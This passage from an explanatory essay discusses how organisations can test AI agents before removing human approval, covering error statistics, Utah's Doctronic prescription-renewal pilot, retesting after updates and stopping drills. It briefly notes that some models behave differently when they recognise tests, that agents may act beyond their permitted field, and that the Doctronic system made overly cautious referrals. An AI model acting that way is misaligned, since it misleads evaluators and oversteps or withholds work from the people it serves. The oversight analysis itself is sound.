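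The record is still useful after one mistake, but the shop would need roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000 to make the same claim, because the highest plausible error rate is then about 4.7 divided by the number of cases.

The same calculation shows how large an audit should be. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. An auditor who recognises only 60% of errors would need 498 cases for the same chance of finding one. These samples are large enough to detect a problem but too small to estimate the error rate well. At a 1% error rate, a sample of 299 contains three errors on average but could easily contain anywhere from none to six.

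The shop should choose the number of cases before it starts testing. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without a mistake. If the shop keeps testing new batches of 300 until one has no mistakes, the same agent has about a 50% chance of passing within 14 batches.

### When the count overstates the evidence

The rule of three assumes that the error rate stays the same, one error doesn't make another more likely, future cases resemble the tested ones, and someone notices every error. A learning agent can break all four assumptions. Its model or its customers may change during the test, a bad lesson in its memory can cause repeated mistakes, and a plausible explanation can hide an error from the person checking it. Some models also recognise tests and behave differently in them, which is another reason to test on real complaints.

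Correlated errors also make a clean record less convincing. Suppose complaints come in groups of 100 with a shared cause, such as a warehouse that packed kettles badly. If errors within a group have a correlation of 0.01, then 3,000 complaints provide about as much evidence as 1,500 independent ones. If the correlation is 0.1, they provide only about as much as 275. The shop should spread its test over several weeks and many products, even if it could collect 3,000 cases in three days.

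For a reflex agent, the number of cases matters less than which rules they test. If 3,000 orders all meet the three conditions for a refund, they test only one of the eight possible combinations. Eight orders, one for each combination, would show more about whether the software follows its rules. The shop still needs a random sample of real complaints to find out whether the rules give customers the right answer.

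### Reliability is different from average success

Two agents that each succeed in 90% of attempts can need very different oversight. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of failing at any task, while the second always fails at one type of task in ten and never at the others. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds all five times on only 59% of tasks, and the second on 90%. Giving the type of task it fails to a person would make the second agent safe, but the first could still fail at any task. Testers therefore need to run each case several times and report the results by type of task.

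An agent can also have a high success rate and still break its limits. Hsu and colleagues define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within its intended bounds, and they want banks to make claims about this that a test can disprove. Such a claim fails if:

- the approval records show that people accept everything by reflex
- the agent carries on after a case leaves the field it was meant for
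- its permissions allow actions that are not on its list
- a control described in the documents is missing from the running system.

They also grade the evidence. At the lowest level, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running anything. At the next, it tests the agent in its own systems, and at the highest, an independent assessor runs the tests. Documents alone are a poor reason to remove approval. For consequential decisions, an organisation should also want independent tests, because its own staff may be eager to finish the project.

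### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic handles prescription renewals. The aim is for renewals eventually not to need a doctor's advance approval. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed despite its title. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines. It then either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

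The agreement removes review in three phases. The last column applies the rule of three, counting each patient as one independent case.

| Phase | What doctors review | Highest plausible error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it goes to the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | 0.3% |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

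The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. It also doesn't set an error rate at which doctors would go back to reviewing renewals in advance, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

The first phase provides little evidence about any particular drug, because it spreads 250 patients over about 190 drugs. The list includes vitamin D, which would rarely do much harm if renewed wrongly, and the blood thinner apixaban, which can cause serious bleeding. The agreement requires only 250 patients in total, although Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which would be a much stronger test.

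The third phase could be slow to reveal a problem. If doctors review 10% of renewals, it takes 2,990 renewals to produce a sample of 299. At 500 renewals a month, that would take about six months, or a year if doctors review only 5%.

The system cannot start new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs, and Doctronic left out all injectable drugs. Fortune reported that the pilot excluded drugs for pain, but the approved list includes ibuprofen and several other painkillers.

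### Results so far

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they asked for more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a recommendation is counted as correct when either doctor accepted it.

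The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favour. A second doctor could overrule the first doctor's objection to a recommendation, but apparently nobody rechecked the recommendations that the first doctor accepted. Both doctors also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they might not learn about a recent hospital stay that the patient forgot to mention. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered this problem and examined whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

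The AI passed the other 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could adjust the system to approve more. That might help patients, but the earlier agreement rates would be weaker evidence about the adjusted system.

Doctronic has also claimed a 99.2% match with doctors' decisions. According to its proposal, that figure comes from treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals, so the 91% from the pilot is more relevant.

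About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system. The state did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

In July, doctors were still reviewing every renewal, and the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). In October, Utah announced more medical pilots and outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

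### Criticism and liability

In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient may otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that nobody had consulted the board. The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had assessed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal.

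That reply answers the concern about the first phase but not the later ones. The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the AI and doctors does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use independently. It is right, because the agreement rate doesn't measure what happened to patients, and a rare but fatal error would barely change it. A fair test would compare harm with and without the AI, including harm from missed doses. Doctronic points out in its proposal that doctors often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that some patients run out of medicine while they wait.

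The agreement protects Doctronic from enforcement action for renewals that follow its terms. It also protects a doctor who relies on the AI and is listed as the prescriber without dealing with the patient. In the later phases, a prescription could therefore name a doctor who had not read the case before the patient got the medicine. Injured patients keep their right to sue Doctronic, which has malpractice insurance for the AI, according to Fortune. But Michelle Mello of Stanford considers the agreement unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, TechTarget reports.

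Utah's plan puts its phases in the right order, starting with routine renewals. Its main weakness is that nobody has published the results that would justify moving to the next phase or returning to the previous one.

### Earned trust or habit

In many workplaces, users switch approval off without a plan for removing it. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, users with 750 sessions chose full automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approval to supervision.

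Some of Anthropic's other data supports that reading. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the employees' interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Employees gave the agent more freedom as its results improved.

But the figures also fit less reassuring explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that the product starts with manual approval, so some experienced users may simply have found the setting they had always wanted. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who had bad experiences with the agent may have given up before their 750th session, leaving the more trusting users in the data. Not every interruption is a caught mistake. When Claude classified the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent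 was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Anthropic's later experiment, in which testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts, suggests that habit plays a part. The usage study can't show how large a part, because it doesn't compare users' choices with the agent's error rate on their work. An organisation could look at whether its staff go back to checking more closely for a while after the agent makes a serious mistake or gets a new model. Many should if their trust rests on evidence, so habit is the likelier explanation if almost nobody does.

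The accountable owner should decide when to end approval and record the evidence for doing so, rather than leave the decision to each user's settings. Anthropic argues against requiring approval of every action, because this can slow people down without making the agent safer. It also notes that software is unusually easy to test. In medicine or law, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, experienced users may have less reason to relax their oversight.

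### When evidence expires

Test results apply to an agent in a particular set-up, which for Hsu and colleagues includes the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, computing environment and accountable owner. Their proposed reliability document includes an "invalidation list" of changes that void it. These include a new field of work, a more consequential type of action, the removal of an important control, a new owner, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. If many agents run on one platform, a material change to the platform voids the documents for all of them.

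Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that void the evidence and require starting again, changes that need only a partial retest, and changes that have no effect. If the shop starts selling sofas, it can require approval for sofa refunds and let the agent keep refunding kettles without approval.

They also suggest that the evidence should expire after a set number of days unless someone renews it. This is a good idea for learning agents, because a gradual change in customers or in the agent's memory may go unnoticed. The table lists suggested differences in retesting between the two types of agent.

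| What has changed | Reflex agent | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| The rules or the model | Rerun every path through the rules and a set of past cases | Return to shadow running on recent cases, with several runs of each |
| A tool or permission | Test the rules that use it | Approve every action that uses it, and repeat the tests with hostile inputs |
| Products or customers | Check that the rules still give the right answers | Approve the new kinds of case until there is enough evidence |
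| Stored memory | Test any rule that reads it | Test the agent with its present memory, not an empty one |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | Check the data and the law at set dates | Repeat a sample of tests at set dates |

After a rule change, a reflex agent should still give the same answers to old cases, except where the programmer meant to change them. Any other difference is a fault that a computer can find in seconds. The organisation also has to confirm that every machine is running the new version, which Knight Capital did not do.

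A learning agent's answers may vary even without an update, so the shop has to compare error rates. If the old model is wrong 1% of the time and the new one 2%, the shop needs to check about 2,300 cases from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A plan agreed in advance, like those the FDA authorises for medical devices, can specify which tests an update must pass, but someone still has to run them.

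Frequent updates therefore limit how much an organisation can learn about an agent's reliability. If the supplier replaces the model every 60 days and staff can properly check 100 cases a day, they will have checked 6,000 cases before the next update. Even a perfect record would show only that the error rate was below 1 in 2,000, and only for the model being replaced. The organisation could ask the supplier to keep the old version available longer. If the supplier won't, the organisation should rely on tighter limits instead of a long record.

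### What should bring approval back

Before removing approval, the owner should write down which events will stop the agent or bring approval back, while nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Some events should stop the agent at once, such as a payment above its limit, an attempt to use a forbidden tool or the discovery that a control is not running. Approval should return for the affected actions after events such as an unexplained jump in refunds or complaints, an untested update or a failed drill in stopping the agent.

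For ordinary errors, the shop can decide in advance how many it must find in a month's audit before it restores approval. Suppose it believes that 0.1% of refunds are wrong and audits 300 a month. If that is right, the audit will find two or more errors in only about one month in 27, so two is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate has risen to 1%, the audit has about an 80% chance of finding at least two errors in any month. A single serious error should be enough to restore approval.

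Anyone on duty should be able to restore approval, but only the owner should be able to remove it again. Restoring it unnecessarily makes some customers wait longer for refunds, while removing it too soon could cost the shop thousands of dollars overnight.

Restoring approval also requires reviewers, who may have moved to other work. If the agent processes 1,000 refunds a day and the one remaining reviewer can properly check only 100, the queue will grow by 900 a day. The shop needs a plan for this, such as reviewing the most urgent claims first, telling other customers about the delay and calling in trained staff from other departments.

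### Practising the stop and the work

The shop should run a stopping drill on an ordinary shift, without telling staff when. It could plant a harmless fault, such as a run of test refunds to a dummy account, and time how long it takes someone to notice and stop the agent. Staff should then find any half-finished refunds, deal with the queue and restart the agent without paying anyone twice. They should also practise going back to the previous version, because Knight's engineers made its losses worse when they removed the new code from healthy servers.

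The drill should sometimes happen at the busiest time of day. A team that can handle one agent's request for help may not cope with hundreds at once, as Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut.

Staff also need to stay able to do the work themselves. Those who see only exceptions may forget what an ordinary case looks like, and those who only audit may never speak to a customer. Regularly deciding cases without the agent is as useful for them as for reviewers, and their decisions give the shop new answers for testing the next model.

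The shop should occasionally have staff handle all the complaints for half a day and record how many they get through and how many they get wrong. If a team that once managed 400 complaints a day can now manage only 250, the shop should plan for 250 a day when the agent stops.
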